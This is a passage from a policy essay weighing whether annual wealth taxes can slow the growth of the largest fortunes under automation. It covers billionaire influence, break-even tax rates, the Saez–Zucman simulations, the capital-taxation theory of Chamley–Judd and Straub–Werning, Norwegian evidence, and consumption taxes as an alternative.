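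Gilens's data don't measure the influence of billionaires, though Enns thinks the super-rich probably do have undue influence. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright tried to fill part of this gap with a pilot survey of 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, published in 2013. Only 17% of them wanted the government to redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the general public. The respondents were also unusually active in politics. But the survey covered few people, most of them far poorer than a billionaire, and it did not measure how often they got the policies they wanted.

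Campaign spending gives a more direct view of the very richest. Enns cites research on donor networks that can require members to give more each year than one of Gilens's affluent families earns. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that opponents of Proposition 40 raised about ten times as much as supporters, and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million. The opponents won, but that does not prove that their money decided the vote. Gelman offers a counterexample in the recent New York mayoral election, which rich donors could not win for Andrew Cuomo. Billionaires plausibly have more influence than other citizens, but the important question for a wealth tax is how much of that influence they would lose if they were less rich, and these studies do not measure it.

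### Changing the rules instead

Marquis (2026), in *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, calls wealth taxes justified and overdue but argues that wealth will keep concentrating in the same few hands until governments confront corporate power directly. Suppose a company earns $5 billion a year, of which $2 billion comes from having no serious competitors. At 20 times its profit, it is worth $100 billion. A 2% wealth tax on its owners raises $2 billion a year, but customers keep paying the extra $2 billion in higher prices. If regulators open the market to competitors instead, customers save the $2 billion and the company's value falls to $60 billion, so the owners immediately lose 40% of their fortune without any tax.

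Mazzucato makes a related argument for "pre-distribution", which means setting the rules of the economy so that incomes are more equal before any tax. Mazzucato says redistribution only "settles old accounts". Competition law, patent lengths and conditions on public research money can all serve as pre-distribution, and public stakes in AI companies could too.

Neither writer rejects wealth taxes, and there are good reasons to use them alongside competition law. Someone who made $50 billion from a monopoly and then moved the money into an index fund will keep it even if regulators later break up the monopoly. A wealth tax can reach that fortune, but it does nothing for the monopoly's customers.

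The two approaches do conflict over revenue. In the example above, breaking the monopoly reduces the yield of the 2% tax from $2 billion a year to $1.2 billion. A government that had promised the money to hospitals would have a reason to leave the monopoly alone.

### Moving power to the government

A wealth tax takes spending power from rich people and gives it to a government that already controls the police, the courts and the army. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that unpopular causes need many possible sources of money. He noted that a few wealthy individuals had often paid for radical movements, citing Friedrich Engels's support for Karl Marx as one example. The tax would also give officials some discretion over individual owners, because a private company has no market price and its value must be estimated. At a 2% rate, an official who values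 a company at $2 billion instead of $1 billion adds $20 million a year to its owner's bill. A government could use such valuations to punish the owner of a hostile newspaper.

At today's scale the shift in spending power would be small, because the $120 billion that Saez and Zucman estimated a 1% tax would raise is less than 2% of current annual federal spending. The effect on company control depends on how owners pay. If they sell shares to raise cash, the votes go to other investors. If the government accepts shares as payment, it gets the votes, and after 20 years of a 2% tax it would hold a third of a founder's original stake.

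The worry becomes much more serious under full automation. If most people had no wages and lived on payments financed by taxes on capital, the government would control their incomes, and they could no longer pressure it by striking. The design of the payments would then matter as much as the tax. An equal payment to every citizen, fixed in law, would give officials less room to reward their supporters than benefits they could adjust each year.

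## What tax rate would slow the growth of large fortunes

Any annual wealth tax leaves a fortune smaller than it would otherwise have been. For the third premise to hold, a tax at a rate some government might adopt must also stop the largest fortunes from growing faster than the economy, or at least slow their growth noticeably.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a fortune grows at a rate g each year after its owner's spending, the economy grows at a rate e, and the government takes a fraction t of the fortune at the end of the year. The fortune keeps rising relative to the economy as long as

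(1 + g)(1 − t) > 1 + e,

so the tax rate that just holds it steady is

t = (g − e) / (1 + g).

If a fortune grows 15% a year and the economy 5%, an annual wealth tax of about 8.7% (0.10/1.15) would keep the fortune from growing relative to the economy. Over 20 years, the economy multiplies by 2.7. The fortune multiplies by 16.4 without a tax, by 10.9 with a 2% tax and by 5.9 with a 5% tax. Even with the 5% tax, the fortune more than doubles relative to the economy.

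A single 5% levy barely changes this path. The fortune regains its old size in about four and a half months, and its old size relative to the economy in about seven months. The owner still stays 5% poorer than without the levy, with 15.5 times the original sum after 20 years instead of 16.4.

For a fortune that grows 6% a year, the break-even rate is only 0.9%. Without a tax, the fortune multiplies by 3.2 in 20 years, a little faster than the economy, and a 2% tax reduces that to 2.1. The 2% tax removes a third of the final fortune in both examples, but only the slower-growing fortune ends up smaller relative to the economy.

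The break-even tax rate depends mainly on the gap between the two growth rates. If automation raised the economy's growth to 20% and the fortune's to 30%, the break-even rate would fall slightly, to 7.7%. If it raised the fortune's growth to 30% but left the economy's unchanged, the break-even rate would be 19%.

### One fortune and a group of fortunes

The 15% in the example matches the recent growth of American billionaires' combined wealth. Saez and Zucman (2026), in a letter supporting a wealth tax bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, estimate that this wealth rose from $3.5 trillion in 2019 to $8.2 trillion at the end of 2025, which is 15% a year. Most of the rise came in the last three years, when it grew by 20%, 28% and 22%. In the three years before that, it grew by about 7% a year.

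The combined wealth of billionaires can grow much faster than the wealth of any one of them, because new people join the group. Suppose ten people have $2 billion each, two more have $960 million each, and everyone's wealth grows by 5%. The original ten now have $21 billion in total, and the other two have become billionaires with about $1 billion each. The billionaires' combined wealth has risen from $20 billion to about $23 billion, or 15%, although each person's wealth grew by only 5%. New entrants are common. The American Prospect's *billionaire wealth has doubled so far this decade* (2026) cites a count of 1,370 US billionaires in 2021 and 1,990 in 2024. The Forbes list that Saez and Zucman use is much shorter, with 938 names at the start of 2026.

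Tracking a fixed number of the richest people still overstates how fast individual fortunes grow, because the people change. The 400 richest Americans had about $300 billion in 1982, in today's dollars, and $6.6 trillion in 2025, according to *Funding the Future While Reducing Inequality*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts. Their combined wealth grew about 7.5% a year, but the people on the 2025 list were mostly not those on the 1982 list. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, was not born until 1984. Each year, people whose fortunes soared replace those whose fortunes lagged, which adds to the list's growth.

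Individual fortunes also grow at very different rates. Zuckerberg's grew from $61 billion in 2018 to $220 billion in March 2026, or about 19% a year. Jeff Bezos's grew from $160 billion to $218 billion, or about 4% a year, partly because he divided his Amazon shares in a divorce. With the economy growing at 5% a year, the annual wealth tax needed to keep each fortune from outgrowing it would have been about 12% for Zuckerberg and zero for Bezos.

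### A simulated tax since 1982

Saez and Zucman's simulation of a US wealth tax in force since 1982 takes this turnover into account. They start with the actual Forbes fortunes and reduce each one for every year that its owner, or the owner's parents, would have paid the tax. A billionaire who had paid 3% for ten years would keep 0.97^10, or 74%, of the actual fortune. The three versions below have top rates of 3% above $1 billion, 10% above $1 billion, and 8% above $10 billion.

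| | Actual, 2018 | 3% top rate | 8% top rate | 10% top rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | $160bn | $87bn | $43bn | $24bn |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $61bn | $44bn | $29bn | $21bn |
| Bill Gates | $97bn | $36bn | $10bn | $4bn |
| Jim Walton (Walmart heir) | $45bn | $15bn | $5bn | $2bn |
| Top 400's share of US wealth | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Tax from the top 400 in 2018 | None | $49bn | $62bn | $66bn |

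The top 400's share was 0.9% in 1982. With a 3% top rate it would still have more than doubled, and only the 10% rate would have kept it near its starting point. The break-even formula gives a much lower rate. The share grew by about 3.7% a year, so a tax of about 3.5% should have held it steady if the same people had paid every year. But the billionaires of 2018 had been on the list for only 15 years on average, and new people kept joining who would have paid little or no tax until then.

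The simulation therefore casts doubt on the claim in the letter to Sanders that a 5% tax would bring the growth of top fortunes down to that of average family income. According to the letter, top fortunes grew by 6.5% a year after inflation between 1982 and 2025, while average family income grew by 1.2%. The formula does give 5% for those figures, but only if the same fortunes pay every year. The letter also estimates that if the tax had existed since 1980, today's ten richest Americans would have $888 billion instead of $2,562 billion, or about a third as much. If all ten fortunes had paid for 45 years, they would be only a tenth of their current size.

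A wealth tax thus shrinks old fortunes more than it reduces the number of large fortunes. That may be enough for someone who mainly fears dynasties, since Saez and Zucman expect the richest people under such a tax to be younger and more often active founders. The distinction also matters for forecasts of full automation, in which heirs stay rich and newcomers can no longer catch up. In that case fewer new fortunes would form, so a given tax rate would reduce concentration more, provided that returns on wealth did not also rise.

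The simulation generously assumes that nobody evades the tax, that the shares grow as fast as they did without it, and that owners cut their spending and giving in proportion to their wealth. In *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders’ Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of wealth taxes, Watson and Durante expect billionaires to avoid about 33% of a 5% tax. Saez and Zucman's letter allows for 10%. At the 33% rate of avoidance, a 5% tax would work like one of about 3.4%, and the fortune in the 15% example would multiply by 8.3 instead of 5.9.

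Watson and Durante also warn that billionaires might spend their money instead of investing it, which would reduce revenue but shrink fortunes faster. In Marginal Revolution's *Wojciech Kopczuk on wealth taxation* (2019), the economist Tyler Cowen raises the possibility that the tax would push more production into non-profit institutions, which founders might still control.

There is little direct evidence to check the simulation against. Saez and Zucman cite one study of Denmark's former wealth tax, which found a sizable long-run effect on the largest fortunes. In a 2019 poll, 73% of economists agreed that a wealth tax would reduce the concentration of wealth and 12% disagreed. Those who agreed could still expect concentration to keep rising, but more slowly.

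### The rates on offer

Peter Barnes, a former Treasury tax lawyer, proposes the lowest rate in the current American debate, about 0.5% on households with more than $10 million (Witman 2026, *Billionaire-only wealth taxes are 'class warfare,' says ex-Treasury tax lawyer*). Zurich already taxes a $1 billion fortune at an effective rate of 0.7% (Ma 2026, *One of the world's richest countries has taxed personal wealth*).

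Zucman's best-known proposal, set out in *A blueprint for a coordinated minimum effective taxation standard* (Zucman, 2024), would require people with more than $1 billion to pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. The taxes they already pay would count toward this minimum. He estimates these at 0.3% of billionaires' wealth, so the average increase would be about 1.7% of their wealth rather than the full 2%. In October 2025, French lawmakers rejected a version for fortunes of at least €100 million.

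Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2026 bill would tax wealth above $50 million at 2% and wealth above $1 billion at 3%, or 6% if Congress also created public health insurance for everyone. The bill from Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna would tax billionaires at 5% a year. That tax would apply to the whole fortune once it passes $1 billion, so someone with $1.01 billion would owe about $50 million and end up poorer than someone with $999 million.

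Senator Chris Van Hollen would instead add a surtax of up to 12% on high incomes, according to Rainey's *Democrats Eye New Wealth Taxes, Even as California Ballot Initiative Falters* (2026). Saez and Zucman estimate that the 400 richest Americans reported income equal to 2.8% of their wealth in 2014. At that ratio, the surtax would cost them about 0.3% of their wealth a year.

The table applies each tax to the whole of a very large fortune for 20 years, assuming no tax avoidance. The economy grows to 2.7 times its initial size over the same period.

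| Tax | Share of the fortune taken | Fortune multiplies by, at 15% growth | At 6% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| California's Proposition 40 (rejected) | 5%, once | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Van Hollen's income surtax | About 0.3% a year | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Barnes | 0.5% a year | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Zurich (in force) | 0.7% a year | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| Zucman's minimum tax | About 1.7% a year extra | 11.6 | 2.3 |
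| Warren | 3% a year | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Spain's top rate (in force) | 3.5% a year | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Sanders and Khanna | 5% a year | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Warren, with public health insurance | 6% a year | 4.7 | 0.9 |

Zucman's minimum tax is enough to make a fortune growing at 6% shrink relative to the economy, but none of the proposals would do this to one growing at 15%. Watson and Durante identify Spain's 3.5% as the highest wealth tax rate now in force among OECD countries, and it is well under half the 8.7% needed at 15% growth. Saez and Zucman acknowledge in a second letter (2026) that under Warren's bill, with rates of 2% and 3%, top wealth would most likely keep growing at least as fast as the economy.

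### The case for a low rate

The economist Nancy Folbre supports taxing the rich but doubts that a 2% tax would reduce inequality. In the Truthout interview *Wealth Taxes Will Barely Slow Inequality*, she argues that it could at best slow the rise in inequality, and compares it to shaving about 2% off the spire of a large cathedral. The interview dates from the French debate of late 2025, and Resilience (2026) republished it in November 2026.

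Her image understates the effect of an annual tax, which takes another 2% every year and removes a third of the spire over 20 years. But she is right about the direction if fortunes grow anywhere near 15% a year, because the spire would still rise much faster than the rest of the cathedral.

Folbre still values the tax, partly as a symbol and partly for its revenue. She notes that 86% of respondents in a French poll supported the 2% tax, and attributes this largely to the hope of avoiding cuts to social spending and pensions. In Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026), Zucman says that taxing the super-rich makes it easier to ask everyone else to pay a bit more.

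Raising revenue does not require a high rate. In the 15% example, a $1 billion fortune yields $1.8 billion in tax over 20 years at 2%, $3.0 billion at 5% and $3.3 billion at the break-even rate. Revenue rises more slowly than the rate because higher rates leave less wealth to tax later. Taxing more people adds more revenue than raising the rate. Saez and Zucman estimate that Warren's bill would raise $514 billion in its first year from about 260,000 households, compared with $369 billion from the Sanders–Khanna tax on 938 billionaires. Other estimates are much lower. Reason's *The Hidden Costs of Elizabeth Warren's 'Ultra-Millionaire' Tax* (2026) cites a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that the nearly identical 2021 version would raise $2.1 trillion over ten years, about a third of what Saez and Zucman now expect.

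Even the lower figure would pay for a great deal, but the largest fortunes could still grow under the tax. In *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth*, Senator Bernie Sanders' office promises $12,000 in the first year to a family of four with an income of $150,000 or less, and calculates that Elon Musk, then worth $833 billion, would owe $42 billion. Three months later his fortune passed $1 trillion, a gain about four times as large as that tax.

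## Who pays when capital is taxed

Critics expect workers to end up paying for a tax high enough to slow the growth of the largest fortunes, because owners would save and invest less and wages would fall. If the lost wages outweigh what the tax achieves, the fourth premise fails.

### How a tax on owners can lower wages

Suppose machines earn 4% a year and their owners refuse to keep saving for less. A 20% tax on capital income leaves the owners with 3.2%, so they spend some of their wealth instead of reinvesting it. As machines become scarcer, each one earns more. The number of machines stops falling once they earn 5%, which leaves 4% after tax. Owners then get the same return as before, but workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less.

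A small model shows how large the effect could be. Let output be

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and a is the capital share. Machines never wear out, and savers insist on an after-tax return r. With a tax on capital income at rate t, the capital stock settles where

(1 − t)·a·Y/K = r.

If labour and technology stay fixed, long-run wages are then proportional to

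(1 − t)^(a/(1−a)).

When capital's share of income is one third, a 20% tax shrinks the capital stock by 28% and wages by 11%. If that share were 0.6, as it might be after a lot of automation, the same tax would shrink the capital stock by 43% and wages by 28%.

Giving workers all the revenue does not make up for this. Their total income is wages plus revenue, or (1 − a + at)·Y. The first small increase in the tax lowers their wages by as much as it raises in revenue, and each further increase lowers wages by more than it raises. Their long-run income is therefore highest when t is zero. The table sets output without a tax at 100.

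| Capital share | Tax on capital income | Wages | Revenue | Workers' total | Owners' income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | None | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| One third | 20% | 59.6 | 6.0 | 65.6 | 23.9 |
| One third | 50% | 47.1 | 11.8 | 58.9 | 11.8 |
| 0.6 | None | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 28.6 | 8.6 | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 14.1 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 10.6 |

The tax also shrinks owners' fortunes, because they earn the same return on each machine but own fewer machines. At a capital share of one third and a 20% tax, owners' income falls by 28% and workers' income by 1.6%. Someone who wants the tax mainly to limit the power of the rich could look at this table and call it a success despite the loss to workers.

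An annual wealth tax works the same way in this model. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 1% tax on all capital also pushes the return before tax up to 5%, and wages fall by the same amount.

### The Chamley–Judd result and its correction

Kenneth Judd (1985) and Christophe Chamley (1986) reached a similar conclusion in fuller models. In Judd's main model, capitalists live off their capital forever, workers spend everything they receive, and the government neither borrows nor saves. He concluded that the tax on capital should be zero in the long run, even if the government cares only about workers. Many economists took this as a strong reason to leave capital untaxed, at least eventually.

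Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the models Chamley and Judd used do not imply that the best long-run tax rate on capital is zero. Judd's proof assumes that the economy settles into a steady state under the best policy, but whether it does depends on how owners react when they learn of a future tax. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, likewise traces the zero rate to an unstated assumption about how saving responds.

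A future tax on capital may lead people to save less because it lowers the return on saving, or to save more because it will leave them poorer later. With a lower return, people have to save more to reach the same goal: someone who wants $1 million in 20 years has to set aside $377,000 today at a 5% return, but $456,000 at 4%. Which effect is larger depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when the return on saving changes. If it is below one, people save more overall.

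In that case a government can raise investment now by promising higher taxes later. Straub and Werning prove that in Judd's model the capital tax that is best for workers then rises over time and never returns to zero. In one of their simulations, with an elasticity of 0.8, the tax approaches about 5% of wealth a year in the first few decades and eventually reaches about 85%. With an elasticity above one, the tax falls to zero in their simulations, but this can take centuries.

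The 85% should not be read as advice, because in the same simulation workers' consumption falls towards zero in the distant future. The government accepts this because it discounts the future by about 5% a year, so a worker living a century from now counts for less than 1% as much as a worker today. Straub and Werning also point out that a permanent tax increase still shrinks the capital stock in the long run, whatever the elasticity. Taxing capital can therefore still lower wages, even though their correction removes the theorem against it.

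### The years before the long run

When a capital tax starts, the capital stock has not yet changed, so wages stay the same and workers gain all the revenue. In the small model with a capital share of one third, a 20% tax raises workers' total income by 10% in the first year. The 1.6% loss comes only after the capital stock has shrunk.

How long that takes depends on how fast owners run down their wealth. If they always spend 4% of it a year, the long-run return is the same 4% as before. With fixed technology and no depreciation, workers then stay better off than they would be without the tax for about 76 years. At a capital share of 0.6, their income rises by 30% at first and stays higher for about 101 years. Depreciation would shorten both periods, because owners could shrink the capital stock by not replacing old machines. Comparing only the start and end points leaves out the decades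 of higher income in between.

The model also assumes that all capital income is a normal return. If half of it is instead rent from something in fixed supply, such as land, a 20% tax on all capital income lowers long-run wages by only 4%, because the tax cannot reduce that supply. Workers who receive the revenue end up 5% better off.

Finally, the tax in the model falls on every saver, while most American proposals would tax only a few. The 400 richest Americans own only a small part of the country's wealth. If they saved less because of a tax, other people who were content with a 4% return could buy their shares and finance new factories, and wages might hardly change. The government could also invest the revenue itself, which would change who owns the capital stock but not its size. These replacements work less well if a founder's money comes with knowledge or contacts that other investors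 lack.

### Taxing past saving without discouraging future saving

The gap between the first year and the long run creates a problem for any government. The law professor Hemel (2024) explains it in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* with two famous results. In 1976, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz studied people who work in one period and live off their savings in the next. They found that a government setting its policy before anyone has worked or saved should tax wages but not savings, because a tax on savings discourages both saving and the work that pays for it. In 1980, Stanley Fischer considered the same choice after people had saved. The government can no longer change how much they saved, so it can do the most good by taxing their savings as heavily as it needs to, up to 100%.

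Real governments face both large existing fortunes and saving still to come. In theory, they could take the existing fortunes once and promise never to do it again. Chamley called a single 100% wealth tax "obviously efficient" but ruled it out by assumption. His model instead starts with a 100% tax on capital income and lowers it to zero over time, so its early taxes are much heavier than the light taxation people usually cite him for.

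Savers have good reasons to doubt promises that a wealth tax will be charged only once. In 1798 the US Congress passed a one-time federal property tax to prepare for a possible war with France, then abolished the tax offices in 1802. Congress brought the tax back in 1813, during a war with Britain, and made it annual in 1815. Japan is the main counterexample. Its government charged a one-off levy with a top rate of 90% in 1946–47, under Allied occupation, and an economic boom followed. But a defeated, occupied country could call its situation exceptional more credibly than a rich democracy taxing its billionaires could. In 1999, Donald Trump proposed a one-off levy of 14.25% on the richest Americans to pay off the national debt, but it was never enacted.

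Savers can fear a future levy even when taxes are low. Hemel argues that growing inequality makes a large seizure of wealth more likely, and he calls the resulting disincentive to work and save the "shadow tax of inequality". Suppose savers see a 5% chance each year of a 30% levy. Their expected loss is 1.5% a year, even though the current tax is zero. If an annual wealth tax of 1% reduced that chance to 1%, their expected loss, including the tax, would fall to 1.3%, and the tax would encourage saving.

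This is possible, but only if the modest tax calms political demands rather than leading to larger ones. Hemel acknowledges that a capable tax authority makes a later seizure easier, and that a rich elite may control politics so firmly that it need not fear a levy.

Estimates of the best permanent tax vary widely. Hemel cites work by Mikhail Golosov and co-authors that puts it at 2% of capital income on average, equivalent to a wealth tax of about 0.1% a year. Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva arrive at more than 40% of capital income, or nearly 2% of wealth. Both wealth-tax equivalents are far below the 5% rate in the Sanders–Khanna bill, but the estimates are based on people's living standards and don't include any benefit from reducing the political power of the rich.

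### Automation and the tax on capital

Albrecht argues that automation makes the wage problem worse. For the capital share to approach 100%, owners must keep building machines without needing a higher return. But if saving responds that strongly to the return, owners will also stop building when a tax reduces it. The capital stock shrinks further when machines can easily replace workers. If all countries agreed to charge the same tax, that would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from spending it.

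He is right about the direction, though the effect on wages depends mainly on capital's share of costs. Under competition, a product's price just covers the cost of the machines and workers that make it. If machines account for 60% of costs and become 1% more expensive, wages have to fall by about 1.5%. If machines account for a third of costs, wages fall by 0.5%. The ease of replacing workers with machines matters mostly because it raises capital's share and leaves less capital to tax.

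Obsolescence, which Albrecht stresses elsewhere in his essay, reduces the tax's effect on wages. Machines that lose 30% of their value every year must earn 34% before savers get their 4%. A 1% wealth tax raises the required earnings by only about 3%, to 35%. At a capital share of 0.6, long-run wages fall by about 4%, compared with 28% if machines never lose value.

The argument about wages no longer holds at the limit of full automation, where wages are a negligible part of income. People without capital would have to live on transfers, and a capital tax of zero could leave them with almost nothing. The small model approaches this limit gradually. At a capital share of 90%, a 20% tax with all revenue going to workers nearly triples their income at first and leaves them better off for about 194 years, but their eventual loss is severe.

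When machines can produce everything, including more machines, a tax on capital slows growth instead of lowering wages. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and its owners spend 4% of its value, so that it grows by 6%. A wealth tax of 1%, paid out to people who spend it all, reduces growth to 5%, and a tax of 2% reduces it to 4%. In the first year, these taxes fund transfers of $1 and $2 for each $100 of capital, while having no tax funds no transfers in that or any later year. After about 72 years, the 1% tax funds larger annual transfers than the 2% tax would, because the economy has grown so much larger under the lower tax.

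Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would be "much more inefficient than today", because growth now comes mostly from better technology, whereas in an automated economy it would come from saving. In the example above, the economy after 50 years is 38% smaller under the 2% tax than under the 1% tax. Trammell and Patel would accept a smaller economy to limit inequality, and they expect two other drawbacks of taxation to disappear. Society would no longer need to reward hard work and entrepreneurship, and a tax on capital could no longer push people into too much education to avoid the tax.

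A tax on large inheritances should do less to discourage saving than a tax during life. People seem to care less about what their heirs will receive than about their own future spending, and around half of what they leave is money they had expected to live long enough to use.

Albrecht's objection is most serious for the decades in between, when most people still live on wages and the capital share is rising. A government could respond by starting with a low tax and raising it as wages become less important. Straub and Werning's analysis suggests that announcing this plan might increase saving at first, if owners' elasticity is below one, but the announcement would also give owners years to plan how to avoid the tax.

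### Why the kind of tax matters

A wealth tax shifts the burden towards investors with low returns, as the example of Fredo and Michael showed. Guvenen and colleagues also modelled the effect on the whole US economy. In their model, the most productive entrepreneurs cannot borrow as much as they could profitably use, and some heirs invest large fortunes badly. The researchers replaced a 25% capital income tax with a 1.19% wealth tax that raised the same revenue.

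| | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|
| Capital stock | Up 16.4% |
| Output | Up 9.2% |
| Wages | Up 8.0% |
| Wealth share of the richest 1% | From 36% to 43% |
| Taxes on capital as a share of GDP | From 6.1% to 3.9% |

Wages rise because capital moves to the people who use it best and because capital taxes become lighter relative to the economy. A wealth tax added to existing taxes would not lighten them. The switch also makes the richest 1% considerably richer relative to everyone else (fourth row), which is a bad result for anyone worried about concentrated power.

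The model also taxes assets at book value, which is roughly what the owner paid for them, while most political proposals would tax market value. If a founder's company bought $1 billion of equipment and is now worth $100 billion, a 1.19% tax would cost the founder about $12 million on book value or $1.19 billion on market value. *Book-Value Wealth Taxation, Capital Income Taxation, and Innovation* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2025), a later theoretical paper, stresses that the book-value bill does not depend on whether an innovation succeeds. This protects the reward for innovating but exempts most of the fortune that a successful innovator makes.

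How useful the switch would be under automation depends on why some people earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel expect investing talent to stop mattering once AI systems choose the investments. Moving money towards people with high returns would then reward the size of a fortune rather than skill. Economists disagree even about whether to tax or subsidise capital income. Gerritsen, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Optimal Taxation of Capital Income with Heterogeneous Rates of Return*, find that an efficient tax system taxes capital income whether high returns come from ability or from the size of a fortune. In Guvenen and colleagues' model, the best capital income tax is negative, a subsidy of 13.6%.

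### Evidence from Norway

Norway is one of the few countries that still charge an annual wealth tax, and its banks report customers' holdings directly to the tax authority, so researchers can tell whether people save less or just declare less. *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving* (Ring, 2024) uses a 2010 change in the authority's formula for valuing houses, which gave similar houses different values on either side of certain municipal and district boundaries. Neighbouring families with similar homes could therefore owe different amounts of wealth tax. Ring compared such families according to where they lived before the change, so later moves could not distort the result.

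The families with higher tax bills saved more. Each extra krone of tax raised a household's net financial saving by 3.76 kroner a year, after allowing for the wealth that the tax removed. Most of the money came from after-tax earnings, which rose by 2.37 kroner for each krone of tax, entirely because people who would otherwise have stopped working stayed in work, for example by retiring later. Ring found no change in the share of financial wealth that the families held in stocks.

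He also found that a higher tax on the next krone of wealth reduced saving slightly, while a higher total tax bill increased it by more. His results are consistent with an intertemporal elasticity of substitution between 0.06 and 0.12, far below the value of one at which Straub and Werning's conclusion changes.

This is good evidence that a wealth tax need not make people save less. But Ring studied ordinary well-off households, mostly close to retirement, who paid a tax of about 1% that reached about 15% of taxpayers. A teacher can cover a wealth tax bill by working two more years, but someone who owes $200 million on a $10 billion fortune cannot. The very rich also hold different assets. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (2023), another Norwegian study, reports that about half of the richest 0.1% are business owners. Even for Ring's households, a few years of higher saving do not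 rule out a smaller capital stock after several decades.

The tax can also change what people own. During the years Ring studied, Norway counted an owner-occupied home at 25% of its estimated market value but counted bank deposits in full. For a family already above the threshold, a 1% tax on an extra 4 million kroner costs 40,000 kroner a year if the money is in the bank and 10,000 if it is in the family's home. The tax therefore favours larger houses over lending to businesses. Alstadsæter, Bjørneby and colleagues, in *Saving Effects of a Real-Life Imperfectly Implemented Net Wealth Tax*, examine how such uneven rules affect saving and the choice of assets. Governments do not usually adopt the theoretical tax on all capital at one rate.

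For private companies, the main worry is finding the cash to pay the tax. Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $100 million that earns $5 million a year. A 1% wealth tax costs her $1 million. If she pays 30% income tax on dividends, the company has to pay out about $1.43 million to cover this, or 29% of its profit. A large company can absorb that, but a young one that needs every dollar for expansion may have to borrow, sell shares or grow more slowly. *A wealth tax at work* (Thoresen, Ring and colleagues, 2021) uses Norwegian administrative records to examine how far the tax leaves private firms short of cash. Its analysis is descriptive, so it can identify owners who are short of cash but cannot establish how much more their companies would have invested without the tax.

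## Other ways to share the returns from automation

Besides taxing wealth, a government could share the returns from automation by taxing spending, the machines that replace workers, monopoly profits or inheritances, or by acquiring shares in companies. Most of these policies raise money without changing who controls a company.

| Policy | What it charges | Effect on the largest fortunes | Effect on a founder's control |
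|---|---|---|---|
| Annual wealth tax | Net worth | Shrinks them if the rate is high enough | Falls only if the founder sells voting shares |
| Consumption tax | Spending | Small, because the very rich spend little of their wealth | None |
| Robot, compute or token tax | Automation equipment or its use | Slightly lower profits | None |
| Higher capital income tax | Dividends, profits and realised gains | Slower growth, but unsold shares escape | Little |
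| Tax on rents | Land and excess profits | Shrinks fortunes that come from rents | None |
| Inheritance tax | Wealth that passes on at death | Shrinks them once a generation | Falls if the heirs sell voting shares |
| Minimum spending rule | Nothing, but owners must spend | Slows their growth | Falls only if the founder sells voting shares |
| Public fund that receives new shares | Ownership of companies | Shrinks them at once | Falls if the new shares carry votes |

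### Taxing what people spend

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use much of the output, for example to build more data centres. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek serves unpaid on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into their analysis.

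About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and this source shrinks with labour's share of income. Let a be the capital share, and let ε be the percentage by which people cut their work when their take-home pay falls by 1%. The most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − a) / (1 + ε(1 − a)).

If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when the capital share is one third, 33% when it is 0.6, and less than 10% when it is 0.9. All federal, state and local taxes together now raise revenue equal to about 25% of US output.

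Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on consumption taxes in the first stage. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on the wealth people already have. Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings and will earn $400,000 in wages. If a 25% tax is added to shop prices, their $500,000 buys $400,000 of goods. A 20% tax on both the wages and the savings would also leave them with $400,000. In general, a consumption tax at rate c is equivalent to a tax of c/(1 + c) on wages and initial wealth.

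A constant consumption tax doesn't reduce the reward for saving. With the 25% tax, $100 buys $80 of goods today. If the $100 earns 5% first, it buys $84 next year, which is 5% more. A 20% tax on capital income would cut that reward to 4%. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing a capital income tax with a consumption tax can leave everyone at least as well off. Their proof adapts the Chamley–Judd argument and assumes, among other things, that nobody has trouble borrowing and that people's earning power stays constant.

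The part of the tax that falls on existing wealth works like a one-off levy. If a government unexpectedly introduces the 25% tax, someone with $1 billion loses a fifth of what the money can buy. Savers may then fear that the government will raise the rate, just as they may fear a second levy.

If wages disappeared entirely, a consumption tax could in theory make everyone's consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment. At a rate of 900%, the government would collect $90 of every $100 spent and could divide the money equally among everyone. By comparison, a rate of about 37.5% would replace all current US taxes. In practice, people would evade a 900% tax or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood recommend adding a tax on capital income if these problems keep the consumption tax too low.

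Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, also wants to tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them, though he doubts that AI is hurting workers at all. He would combine this tax with ending subsidies for data centres and their power supply.

Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with the amount. But consumption taxes do little about concentrated power. A founder with $10 billion of shares who lives on $20 million a year would pay only about $4 million under the 25% tax, and could still buy as many voting shares as before because the tax applies only to consumer goods.

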